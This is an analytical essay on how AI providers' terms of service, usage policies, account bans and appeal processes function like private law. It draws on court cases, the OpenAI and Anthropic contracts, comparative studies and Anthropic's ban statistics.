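# Terms of service as de facto law when AI provides essential services

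## How a private contract can work like law

Terms of service are the standard contract a user must accept to use an online service. The provider writes them and does not negotiate. Companies that sell access to AI systems, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, add a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the system. The company looks for breaches itself, and its heaviest ordinary penalty is an account ban, which closes the user's account or blocks it indefinitely.

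A provider that bans a user is doing much the same thing as a shop that turns away a customer, which the law mostly allows. The comparison weakens if people come to need AI systems to earn a living, study or deal with public offices. A ban could then harm someone as much as a fine or a lost licence, but without the legal safeguards that apply to those penalties. Terms of service are "de facto law" in the sense that they have some of the effects of law on users, even though no legislature passed them.

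### How the terms bind a user

Lawyers call this kind of agreement a contract of adhesion. One side drafts the whole text, and the other side can take it or go without. US courts generally enforce such contracts if the user had notice of the terms and did something that showed assent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a law firm's article of May 2026, lists four forms that California courts recognise:

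- **Browsewrap:** the user supposedly accepts just by browsing the site. Courts are least likely to enforce this form.
- **Sign-in-wrap:** the sign-up screen states that signing up means accepting the terms, and links to them.
- **Clickwrap:** the user clicks a button marked "I agree".
- **Scrollwrap:** the user must scroll through the whole text to reach that button.

None of the four requires the user to read anything. The law firm Orrick (2026) described a ruling under Pennsylvania law in which the court held a user to terms behind a bold blue link, reasoning that a reasonably prudent person would have seen the link.

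AI providers require users to do very little to show assent. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) state, "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms." Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, a contract forms when the user confirms acceptance or uses the service. ChatGPT's home page has a notice saying that messaging the chatbot counts as agreement, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit pointed out that a person can type and send a message without looking at the notice. The firm thought a court might treat the notice like browsewrap.

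Judges have become stricter about such screens. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to hold a subscriber to terms because she had never clearly agreed to them on any of the four pages she clicked through. The law professor Goldman (2026), in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?*, reported that a later court upheld a different ClassPass screen, where the heading made it plain that the user was signing up and the link to the terms stood out. In August 2026 a federal court in California applied the *Chabolla* test to xAI's chatbot Grok and found that its terms did not bind the user who was suing. According to Goldman's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, the judge objected to pale grey and white text that sat below a line meant for people who already had accounts. The user did not challenge the content of the terms.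 According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*, he argued only that he never received notice of them, a defect that a company can fix by redesigning a web page.

Providers also reserve the right to change the terms later, and courts have disagreed about whether this makes the terms unenforceable. A judge held a user of the photo-storage site Photobucket to its 2024 terms because the version in force when she joined had warned that new ones might follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026). In *Kaitlyn Trimble v. Entrata, Inc* (2026), the Fourth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to enforce an arbitration clause (which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court) in the terms of a website where tenants paid their rent. Those terms could change without notice and applied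 to anyone who visited, so a tenant who opened the site to check for changes had already accepted them. The majority held that a company with that much freedom had promised nothing, so it could not enforce the clause. That reasoning rests on Maryland law. The same court had said in an earlier case that other states were free to disagree, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Finds Unilateral Change in Terms Provision Rendered the Arbitration Agreement* (2025).

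These wins decide where a dispute is heard and by whom, so they are of limited use to someone who has lost an account. A user who shows that no contract exists may get into court, but she will have no contractual right to get the service back.

### One company in every role

Suppose a freelance translator loses her account because her provider believes she broke its usage policy. The provider's employees wrote that policy, and she cannot vote them in or out as she could legislators.

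The provider's software or staff then flagged her conversations. Police would often need a judge's permission to read a person's private messages, but the company already had hers on its servers. An employee or a program decided that the flagged text broke the rule. In a criminal trial, she would hear the charge and answer it before a judge who does not work for the prosecutor. Finally, the company disabled her login immediately, without needing a court order. If she appeals, her appeal goes to the same company.

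In a legal system, these jobs belong to different bodies so that each can check the others. *Lawless*, Suzor's book about how technology companies govern their users, describes courts as a check that laws "are validly made and fairly enforced". Nobody outside the provider does that for the translator unless she can sue, and the contract may also limit her ability to do so. A player of the mobile game Pokémon GO said he found his account banned on 8 February 2025 over software he denied using. He sued the company, Niantic, for $9 million in a New York State court, and Niantic asked the court to send the case to arbitration under its terms of service.

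Combining these roles can be reasonable. A restaurant owner also writes the house rules, notices the drunk guest, decides he has had enough and makes him leave, and few people would want a hearing first. Speed also matters when an account is being used for fraud or to plan violence. Combining the roles becomes a serious problem when mistakes badly harm the user and no one else can correct them.

### Private governance and the freedom to leave

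Legal scholars worked out most of this argument before AI chatbots existed. Around 2000, Lawrence Lessig warned that the architecture of technology, which he called "code", could threaten liberty. Software can control conduct much as law does, and often more completely, because it can make an act impossible instead of threatening a penalty afterwards. Lessig thought that markets and social norms might soften the danger. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) argues that markets made it worse and norms did little, so that private companies now hold "power akin to government". Boulos proposes a legal right for AI agents to access other companies' platforms, which would help firms like Imbue, the agent developer where he is head of policy.

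For *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) interviewed people who had built the moderation systems at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and studied internal documents. She found detailed written rules, staff trained to apply them, and regular revision under pressure from governments, the press and outside groups. She thought this resembled a legal system more than an editor choosing what to print. It also had gaps that a legal system should not have, since ordinary users lacked a proper appeal and the companies openly applied different rules to some powerful people. Users had almost no influence over the companies unless they left or got a government, a journalist or a lobby group to take an interest.

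Klonick credited these companies with resisting many government demands to remove speech, and she feared that a law imposing one set of rules on everyone would weaken their reasons to moderate well. Her account fits AI services imperfectly. Social media users had only indirect power because the money came from advertisers. Someone who pays a monthly fee for a chatbot can apply more direct pressure by cancelling, though the pressure from a single customer is small.

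In *Digital constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Suzor (2016) assessed the terms of 15 large social media platforms against the rule of law, the principle that those who hold power must follow known rules. He looked at limits on the company's power, the procedure for closing accounts, clarity, rules on changing the terms, and ways to settle disputes. All 15 gave the company broad discretion, and most let it close an account at any time, in many cases for any reason or none. All 15 also let the company change the terms on its own. About half promised to tell users about changes, while several left users to keep checking the page themselves.

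Facebook tried something closer to consent. From 2009, it let users vote on changes to its terms, and the result was binding if more than 30% of active users took part. In the 2012 vote, 668,872 people took part, fewer than 1% of users, and 88% of them opposed the changes. Facebook made the changes anyway and ended binding votes.

Customers who dislike a company's terms can leave if they have somewhere else to go, which is the usual objection to comparing those terms to law. A state can fine or imprison citizens who disobey its laws, and they must emigrate to escape them, whereas a software company can only stop serving a customer. If its rules are bad, a competitor can offer better ones without a court having to decide what is fair. Suzor doubted that many users have such an alternative, because platforms compete little over their rules and users are tied to the networks where their contacts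 are.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in an essay from around 2021 that a person banned by Google or Apple could lose decades of email, family photographs, purchased films and control of devices at home, all at once. The freedom to leave is little help to someone the company has already banned. Her options depend on whether another provider will accept her and how much of her work she can take with her. The case for treating AI providers as common carriers (businesses that must serve all comers) rests heavily on a separate question, how easily users can switch between AI services.

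### Why the Constitution seldom helps

An American who loses a government benefit or licence can often demand notice and a hearing, because the Constitution forbids the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process. That guarantee, like the guarantee of free speech, applies only to state action, meaning conduct that counts as the government's own, and a private company's decisions normally do not count.

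The most famous exception is the company town of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the town, including its streets, sewers and business block, and paid the deputy sheriff who served as its policeman. A Jehovah's Witness handed out religious literature on the pavement near the post office, refused to leave, and was convicted of trespass. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). Justice Hugo Black wrote that "ownership does not always mean absolute dominion", and that the more an owner opens his property to the public for his own advantage, the more the rights of the people who use it limit his own.

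The Court has read that sentence narrowly, although a broad reading would cover a chatbot open to anyone with an email address. Chickasaw had all the features of an ordinary town, and the state had used its own criminal law to enforce the company's wishes. In his dissent, Justice Stanley Reed expected that later judges might confine the ruling to company towns.

The Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a private non-profit that ran public access television channels in New York at the city's request. The non-profit showed a film that criticised it, then suspended the film's two producers, who sued for breach of their right to free speech. The Court ruled against them by five votes to four. A private body can count as the state if it performs a function that government has "traditionally and exclusively" performed, if the government compels its action,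 or if the government acts jointly with it. Running elections or a company town meets the first test, but running nursing homes, handling insurance payments and supplying electricity do not.

*First Amendment Leading Case* (2019), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, observed that almost nothing could pass that test. Lower courts have been similarly strict in applying it to the internet. In *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that YouTube is a private forum no matter how many people use it.

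The electricity example matters most for AI because few services are more necessary than electricity, and the Court still did not treat the company supplying it as the state. So proving that people cannot manage without an AI system would not, by itself, give a banned user a constitutional claim. She would have a stronger case if officials had ordered the ban or taken part in it. Otherwise her protection has to come from the contract or from legislation. The Court noted in *Marsh* that states may regulate privately owned bridges, ferries and railways, so a legislature could still create a statutory claim where there is no constitutional one.

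### When a service is essential

Whether lawmakers should do so depends on how much people lose when a provider cuts them off. An essential service is one that people cannot reasonably do without or easily replace. Three conditions help to identify it.

The first condition is that people need the service to do something important, such as earn a living or get medical care. A game with millions of players doesn't meet this condition if they could easily give it up. The second is that the person excluded has no substitute. Someone refused by every provider has none, however many providers there are. The third is that exclusion does serious harm, through lost income, lost files or the time it takes to rebuild. A service can meet one condition but not another. For example, an email account is easy to replace, but losing the messages in the old one can be ruinous.

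There is plenty of evidence that people use AI, but the figures below, from mid-2025, don't measure how many would be stuck without it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot's consumer versions had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* (Gallup, 2025), based on polling, reports that 40% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 8% used it daily.

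Some employers now require staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that using AI was a basic expectation of everyone and would form part of performance reviews. One company's memo does not show how common such requirements are. An employer that requires AI can also supply the account, so an employee banned from her personal account may still be able to work. A freelancer who has built her business around one provider is more vulnerable to a ban.

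The Grok case shows how extensively one person can use a chatbot, but it does not settle whether such use is necessary. Goldman recounts that the user consulted Grok throughout 2025 and 2026 about his investments, health and business projects. The judge noted that he could have used Grok without an account but had chosen to make one. The evidence so far supports calling AI systems widely used and important to some people's work, but it does not show that most users need them.

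## What the terms of the main AI services say

The Constitution seldom protects a banned user, so she has to start with what the company promised in its contract. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, each divide that contract into a usage policy and general terms covering payment, termination and lawsuits. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular features and override the general terms where the two conflict.

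### What a banned user can claim

The table compares OpenAI's consumer terms for most of the world, its consumer terms for Europe, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anthropic's European customers contract with its Irish company under a separate version of those terms. Both companies have separate contracts for businesses and developers.

| | OpenAI, outside Europe | OpenAI, Europe | Anthropic, outside Europe |
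|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a ban | Breach, legal duty, or risk of harm to OpenAI or anyone else | The same, but OpenAI must act "reasonably and objectively" | Believed breach or legal duty; Anthropic may end a paid subscription for any other reason |
| Notice before a ban | No promise | Reasonable efforts, with exceptions | No duty to give any |
| Reasons | No promise | No promise | No promise |
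| Appeal | Through customer support | Through customer support | Through a support page |
| Stored data | No promise of time to export it | Advance notice should allow time to export it | Anthropic may delete it |
| Refunds | None unless the law requires one | Partial refund if the user cancels within 14 days of purchase | None after a breach; partial if Anthropic ends the subscription for another reason |
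| Liability cap | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | No fixed cap for personal use; the same cap as elsewhere for business use | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more |
| Disputes | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | User's local courts; San Francisco courts for business use | San Francisco courts |
| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice if the change materially harms the user | The same | No fixed notice period; continued use counts as acceptance |

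Both companies may also close an unpaid account that nobody has used for over a year.

The terms require different degrees of certainty before a company can act against a user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets it terminate access if it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy. Its general terms require it to "believe" that the user broke them, while OpenAI must "determine" that the user broke its terms. Only OpenAI's European terms expressly require the decision to be reasonable and objective, a standard a judge could use to review it.

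In practice both companies offer somewhat more than their contracts require. OpenAI tells users on a help page that the email notifying them of a closure gives the reason and a link to appeal, though a review does not guarantee that they will get the account back. But OpenAI's *Transparency & Content Moderation* says only that the company "may" notify users with reasons. Anthropic warns users about suspected breaches and invites them to write in if a warning was a mistake. A company can drop a practice like this more easily than a contractual promise. Appealing also carries a small risk in Europe, where OpenAI prohibits "manifestly unfounded submissions" to its appeals process.

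The liability caps limit what a successful claim is worth. A subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic, even if the ban had lost her a client worth thousands. OpenAI also excludes liability for lost profits and lost data. Anthropic requires consumers to cover its losses and legal fees from any actual or alleged breach of the terms. OpenAI requires something similar only from businesses and organisations.

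Outside Europe, a dispute with OpenAI begins with up to 60 days of informal negotiation. A single arbitrator then decides it, and the user cannot join a class action. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50. Users may still bring individual claims in a small claims court, which is probably the most realistic route when the contract caps a claim at a few hundred dollars.

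The freelance translator from the previous section would do better in Europe, but by less than it first appears from the table. For commercial users, an addendum to OpenAI's European terms restores the liability cap, applies California law and sends claims to San Francisco. The translator therefore apparently could not sue OpenAI at home, although someone who uses ChatGPT for personal tasks, such as planning holidays, can.

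People who build on the service have even less protection. ChatGPT users can make and share customised versions of the chatbot, called GPTs. OpenAI's service terms let it remove any GPT "at any time for any reason without notice", so it would not need to show a breach. The builder could not rely on the narrower grounds in the general terms, because the service terms prevail in a conflict.

### What researchers found across providers

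In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) took the standpoint of a consumer in the European Union and examined the contracts of six services: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. They applied 59 questions to 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people answered the questions separately for each service, and an adjudicator resolved the 86 cases where they disagreed.

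All six companies disclaimed any guarantee of the service's quality or availability, even to paying customers. They made users solely responsible for what they typed and what the system produced. They could suspend or terminate an account for a breach, but none explained which breaches would lead to which penalty. Four (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) offered some possibility of human intervention in those decisions.

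The rule on outputs is the hardest of these to defend. A chatbot's output depends partly on its training and on hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation. Pandit and colleagues point out that the user can only change her input and hope for a better result. Under these contracts, she could lose her account over text she neither expected nor wanted.

The study counted only documents that formed part of the contract, so it left out help pages like OpenAI's. Users may therefore get more guidance than the results suggest, although they have no contractual right to it. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary software contracts, and it acknowledges that warranty disclaimers are probably common elsewhere.

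*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared what five companies prohibited in November 2025, using Anthropic's policy, the most detailed, as the baseline. Anthropic covered all 15 broad categories in the paper's table, OpenAI 13, Google 10, DeepSeek eight and xAI seven. The researchers drew the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, so those two were bound to score well.

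A company with a short list of prohibited uses can still be strict. All five companies prohibit illegal activity in general terms, and xAI could use that rule against much of what Anthropic spells out. With a shorter list, users learn less in advance about where the limits are. Google's rules were hard to locate. Davidson and colleagues found a general policy on generative AI but no separate one for Gemini, and Pandit and colleagues could not tell which of Google's account terms applied to Gemini alone. Neither study covered Meta.

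Davidson and colleagues report that xAI's terms require disputes to be heard in Texas, and DeepSeek's require them to be heard in Hangzhou. Pandit and colleagues found that Chinese law governed DeepSeek's contract wherever the customer lived.

### Whose interests the prohibitions serve

Most of the prohibitions protect people other than the user. Both OpenAI and Anthropic ban help with weapons, fraud, harassment and the sexual exploitation of children, for example. Anthropic also bars users from looking for or exploiting weaknesses in a computer system without its owner's authorisation. Its policy expressly permits testing on one's own systems, with the owner's consent, or within an official programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. This rule is precise enough that a user can check beforehand whether she has permission, and an outsider could check afterwards.

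Other clauses keep the provider within the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid use in countries under a US embargo and by people on US sanctions lists. They have little choice, and a competitor under the same law would have to refuse the same customers.

Anthropic went beyond those lists in September 2025, when it announced that it would no longer serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell its products, such as China. A Singapore firm majority-owned by a Chinese company therefore cannot be a customer, regardless of how it would use Claude or whether it is on a sanctions list. The current Usage Policy also prohibits users from giving anyone access in breach of Anthropic's rules on supported regions.

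Anthropic cited national security. It argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own AI models. The second reason is also commercial. The rule is unusual because it depends on who owns the customer. A firm that loses access cannot regain it by changing its behavior, so an appeal would help only if Anthropic had been wrong about the ownership.

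The clauses against building competing products protect the provider's commercial position most directly. OpenAI's general terms have long barred customers from using its output to develop competing models. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, specifically bar customers from using its models to create, score or filter training material for a model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's own, even if someone else trains that model. Research, evaluation and benchmarking remain permitted.

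OpenAI justifies this rule on safety grounds, arguing that a model trained on its output may gain dangerous abilities without the accompanying safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but the rule prohibits using the output to build a safe model that competes with OpenAI and may allow a careless company to build one that does not compete. This suggests that the rule is mainly commercial. Not every provider considers such a rule necessary. Pandit and colleagues found that DeepSeek let customers use its output for training.

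Anthropic prohibits using its consumer services to develop "any products or services that compete with our Services", which covers more than AI models. Claude can translate, so a translator who used it to build a small translation app might be in breach. Anthropic may never ban anyone for that, but the wording would allow it to.

Some rules reflect a company's own view of what people should do with its product, and companies evidently disagree about where to draw the lines. Anthropic bans erotic chats, even between an adult and the model. OpenAI prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and sexual material involving minors, but its policy has no general ban on sexual content for adults. OpenAI also bans real-money gambling and political campaigning.

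In October 2026 Anthropic added a rule of this kind about how users treat Claude, banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, the new policy took effect on 12 November. No law requires the rule, and the abuse harms no other person. Anyone who believes that an AI model can be harmed might class the rule with the clauses that protect third parties, but that belief is disputed, and users did not have to accept it before.

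Anthropic told CBS News that the ban would apply only in "extreme cases" in which users were repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reported that the rule was not aimed at ordinary frustration, criticism or legitimate testing, and that the main sanction was Claude ending the conversation. These limits are sensible, but most of them are missing from the clause. The clause is listed with the rules against promoting suicide and sharing non-consensual intimate images, and Anthropic reserves the right to suspend or terminate access for any suspected violation of the policy. A user banned for insulting Claude could argue that the abuse was not "sustained" or "needless", but Anthropic would decide what those words meant.

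Both companies can also relax their rules for chosen customers, but ordinary subscribers have no comparable chance to negotiate. OpenAI grants exceptions to partners case by case, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with governments, which later led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

### Vague clauses

A catch-all in Anthropic's general terms prohibits users from doing anything that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it or anyone else to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A journalist who asks Claude fair questions and publishes an embarrassing answer could harm Anthropic's reputation, so on a literal reading she has broken the terms. She could argue that Anthropic's belief was unreasonable, but she would have to make that argument to Anthropic or to a court in San Francisco.

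Researchers face a similar difficulty with more specific rules. Anthropic prohibits systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. As Davidson and colleagues note, social scientists routinely use software to classify large numbers of posts or interviews by mood. It is unclear whether a study of loneliness would count as medical, or whether Anthropic meant the rule to cover academic work at all. A cautious researcher might drop the project or switch to another model, and neither decision would appear in any record of enforcement.

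Companies can also create doubt by advertising a use that their terms discourage. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and, according to Davidson and colleagues, announced that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Ten months later the service terms still stated that OpenAI did not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. A patient who asks about her symptoms is using the product as advertised, and she cannot easily tell when information becomes diagnosis.

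Some vagueness in the terms is useful. People who want to misuse a system can read a precise rule and find a way around it, and a company cannot foresee every kind of harm. Legislatures use open words such as "reasonable" for the same reasons. But judges publish their rulings, so the meaning of a vague statute becomes clearer over time. A banned user usually sees only the notice in her own case, so other users learn nothing from it.

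### Which clauses a court would enforce

A provider can close an account without going to court. Whether its terms are legally enforceable therefore matters mainly if the provider wants a further remedy, such as damages or an order that the user stop using its output, or if the user sues to challenge the ban.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubted that providers could do much more than suspend accounts to enforce these restrictions. They observed that AI companies had done so but had not gone to court for damages or an order. Copyright protects human authorship, so it probably does not cover most of what a model writes or the numbers that make up the model. Without a copyright, a company has to rely on its contract, which does not bind a stranger who finds the output on a website. US copyright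 law may also override a contract claim that is in substance a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley thought that bans on competition would be harder to enforce in court than rules against harmful use.

OpenAI's terms transfer any rights it has in the output to the user, so it would struggle to sue the user for copying the output. Anthropic's terms also transfer its rights, but only if the user complies with them.

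This argument is more useful to a rival company facing a claim for damages than to someone who has lost her account. A judge might refuse to award OpenAI anything for a breach of its rule on competing models and still see no reason to make OpenAI restore an account it closed over that breach.

European law gives consumers a more direct way to challenge the terms. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment, contrary to good faith. The directive also lists examples of terms that may be unfair, and Pandit and colleagues matched several of them to the AI contracts. These include terms that let a company change the service on its own without a valid reason, and terms that let the company alone decide whether the service conforms to the contract.

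They called most of these clauses potentially unfair and urged consumer authorities to investigate. They considered DeepSeek's choice of Chinese law plainly unfair because it would force Europeans to bring their claims in China. A provider could answer some of the other objections by showing a good reason for a change, such as a security problem.

The directive's list also includes terms that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless there are serious grounds. In its European terms, OpenAI promises to act reasonably and to try to warn users first, which fits this rule fairly well. The clause Anthropic uses outside Europe, which lets it terminate without notice whenever it believes a user has broken any term, would be harder to defend. A European court would probably still accept an immediate ban for fraud or for hacking a hospital, but the case for one would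 be much weaker if the user had only insulted a chatbot or built a small competing app.

The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. A student banned from ChatGPT can rely on the directive, but the freelance translator probably can't if she uses her account for work. The people whose income depends most on an AI service may therefore have the least protection against its terms.

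## Account bans and appeals at Anthropic and OpenAI

The terms give both companies wide discretion to close accounts, and Anthropic publishes figures on how often it does so. Its reports cover July 2024 to June 2026 in half-year periods (Anthropic, February 2025; Anthropic, August 2025; Anthropic, January 2026; Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

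| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturn rate (share of appeals) | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 3.6% | 0.12% |
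| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.5% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. If the overturn rate had stayed at 3.3%, Anthropic would have lifted about 13,000 bans in the first half of 2026 instead of 42,000.

Growth in the business probably explains part of the increase in bans. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier. A change in what Anthropic counts could also affect the ban figures. In its first two reports, Anthropic mentioned only breaches of the Usage Policy, but in the later two it also mentioned breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The wording was the same in the last two reports,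 so a change in wording cannot explain the jump between them.

None of the four reports breaks the bans down by reason. According to the child safety figures on the same page, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Even if every report led to a separate ban, these cases would account for only about one ban in 750.

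Many of the banned accounts probably did not belong to ordinary customers. The Next Web's June 2026 article *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* put the number of monthly users in the tens of millions. If each ban had hit a different active user, Anthropic would have shut out a large part of its customer base in six months. More likely, a small number of people opened many accounts, often with software, and lost them in bulk.

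### How many bans were mistakes

From January to June 2026, Anthropic overturned a number of bans equal to 0.37% of those it issued. Neither this figure nor the 10.6% overturn rate, which is almost 30 times as high, is the true error rate. A defender of the company could cite the lower figure as evidence that it almost never bans the wrong person, while a critic could apply the higher one to every ban and conclude that about 1.2 million accounts lost access by mistake.

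The 0.37% figure counts a ban as wrong only if the user appealed and won. At least 96% of the bans drew no appeal, but that does not show that Anthropic was right to impose them. Some of the users who didn't appeal knew they had broken the rules, while others may have opened a new account, switched to a competitor or never found the appeal form.

The critic's estimate of 1.2 million mistaken bans is sound only if people who did not appeal were as likely to be innocent as people who did. That is implausible for spammers with thousands of automated accounts, who have little reason to contest each ban. If 10 million of the banned accounts belonged to such spammers and Anthropic was right to close them all, applying the 10.6% rate to the remaining 1.4 million gives about 148,000 mistakes, or about an eighth of the critic's estimate.

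A better estimate would need two numbers that Anthropic does not publish: the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and the share of those appeals that succeed. If Anthropic lifts only mistaken bans, then:

wrongful bans = overturned bans ÷ (share who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

If half of the wrongly banned users appeal and half of those win, the 42,000 successful appeals imply 168,000 wrongful bans, or 1.5% of the total. If only a tenth appeal and half of those win, the figure is 840,000, or 7.4%. These appeal and success rates are invented, though not absurd.

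The formula's starting assumption may also be wrong. Anthropic might restore an account that did break the rules, for example because a hacker was using it or because the reviewer decided to give the owner another chance. The company also judges its own decisions and may uphold a ban that an independent reviewer would lift. A user who does not know what she is accused of will find it hard to disprove the accusation.

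Timing causes smaller problems. Someone banned in late December may appeal in January, so the ban and the appeal fall in different periods. Anthropic may also have left some of the 398,000 appeals undecided at the end of June. It is also unclear from the reports whether two appeals by one person count once or twice. If everyone had appealed twice and Anthropic counted both, the 398,000 appeals would represent 199,000 people, and about 21% of them would have won.

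The same gaps make the rise in the overturn rate hard to interpret. Detection may have become less accurate, reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or more of the appeals may have come from genuine customers. The low success rate of appeals is compatible with accurate bans as well as with unfair reviews, because people who broke the rules can appeal too. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), nevertheless took it as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss one guilty one.

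Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty about wrongful bans by letting an outsider check a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. If 30 out of 1,000 turned out to be wrong, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%. Without such a check, the firmest finding is that Anthropic reversed about 42,000 of its own bans in six months, or more than 230 a day. The reports do not include how long those users were locked out.

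### From detection to appeal

Anthropic's Safeguards Team designs the systems that look for breaches. For known images of child abuse, it uses hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file and compares it with a list. This method produced 12,614 of the reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. A classifier, a program trained on examples to recognise a type of material, produced another 2,018 reports about images not on the list.

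A match with a known image is hard to dispute. But most of the Usage Policy covers conduct that no list could capture, such as fraud or harassment, so a program or an employee has to interpret what the user was doing. With an average of 63,000 bans a day, it is likely that either software makes most of these decisions or human reviewers have little time for each.

新智元 described a user who reported losing an account 15 minutes after opening it, before sending any messages. If that is accurate, Anthropic must have based the ban on something other than what the user typed, such as the user's apparent location. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, alongside repeated breaches of the Usage Policy and breaches of the terms of service.

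Anthropic may warn users before banning them, but they cannot count on it. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a developers' blog, compared the company's help pages and found only one where Anthropic promised to warn users before suspending them. That page was about reporting and removing content, so the promise may not apply to other bans.

To appeal, the user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. The Safeguards Team, which designs the detection systems, also investigates appeals against their results, although different employees may do the two jobs.

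Users' reports of this process in October 2026 were mostly bleak. 新智元 reported that a developer who paid for Max, one of Claude's more expensive plans, lost access on 3 October without warning. Anthropic rejected his appeal, saying he had violated the Usage Policy, but did not cite a clause. When he tried again, Anthropic told him the decision was final. Other users complained that after logging in they saw only a notice that the account would remain closed, with no form to fill in, and that an automated system closed the requests they emailed to support. The article included no response from Anthropic, and people who got their accounts back had less reason to post about it.

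According to Anthropic's help page, banned users on its personal plans can still log in to export their data or delete their account, although the contract lets the company delete the data. The freelance translator could therefore save her old conversations, but she would still have to rebuild her working setup with another provider.

### Identity verification

In April 2026 Anthropic started asking some users to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user must show an original government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies, student cards and digital licences do not qualify. A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic has since added a check for organisations, which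 must provide a legal name, an address and a registration number.

Anthropic's new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July, allows it to collect a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software uses to compare a user's selfie with their ID document. A spokesperson quoted by The Next Web said the checks affect a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. Verification would give them a way to appeal instead of losing access. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* also called verification part of an enhanced appeals process.

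Anthropic's help page describes a broader purpose for verification. It says users may be asked to verify when they try to use certain capabilities, or during routine "platform integrity checks". Verifying does not guarantee access, since the page also has an entry for people who lost their accounts afterward.

Verification can help a person whom the software took for an automated account show that she is real, and it can help the owner of a hacked account show that it belongs to her. It is much less useful in a dispute about content, because confirming the translator's identity does not establish whether the text that Anthropic flagged broke a rule.

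The checks also make an appeal more burdensome, because the user must give sensitive data to a company that may already have decided against her. The Next Web reported that the chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and then reversed the decision after users objected. In a separate security incident, about 2,500 Persona files turned up on a system authorised for US government use. In Illinois, a company that collects facial geometry without proper consent faces penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation.

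Identity checks could also make bans harder to escape. A banned user can usually open another account with a new email address, but she can't easily change her face and probably has only one passport. If a provider compared new applicants with people it had already banned, a ban would apply to the person and not just the account. That would stop more fraudsters from returning, but it would also remove the easiest remedy for someone the provider had banned by mistake.

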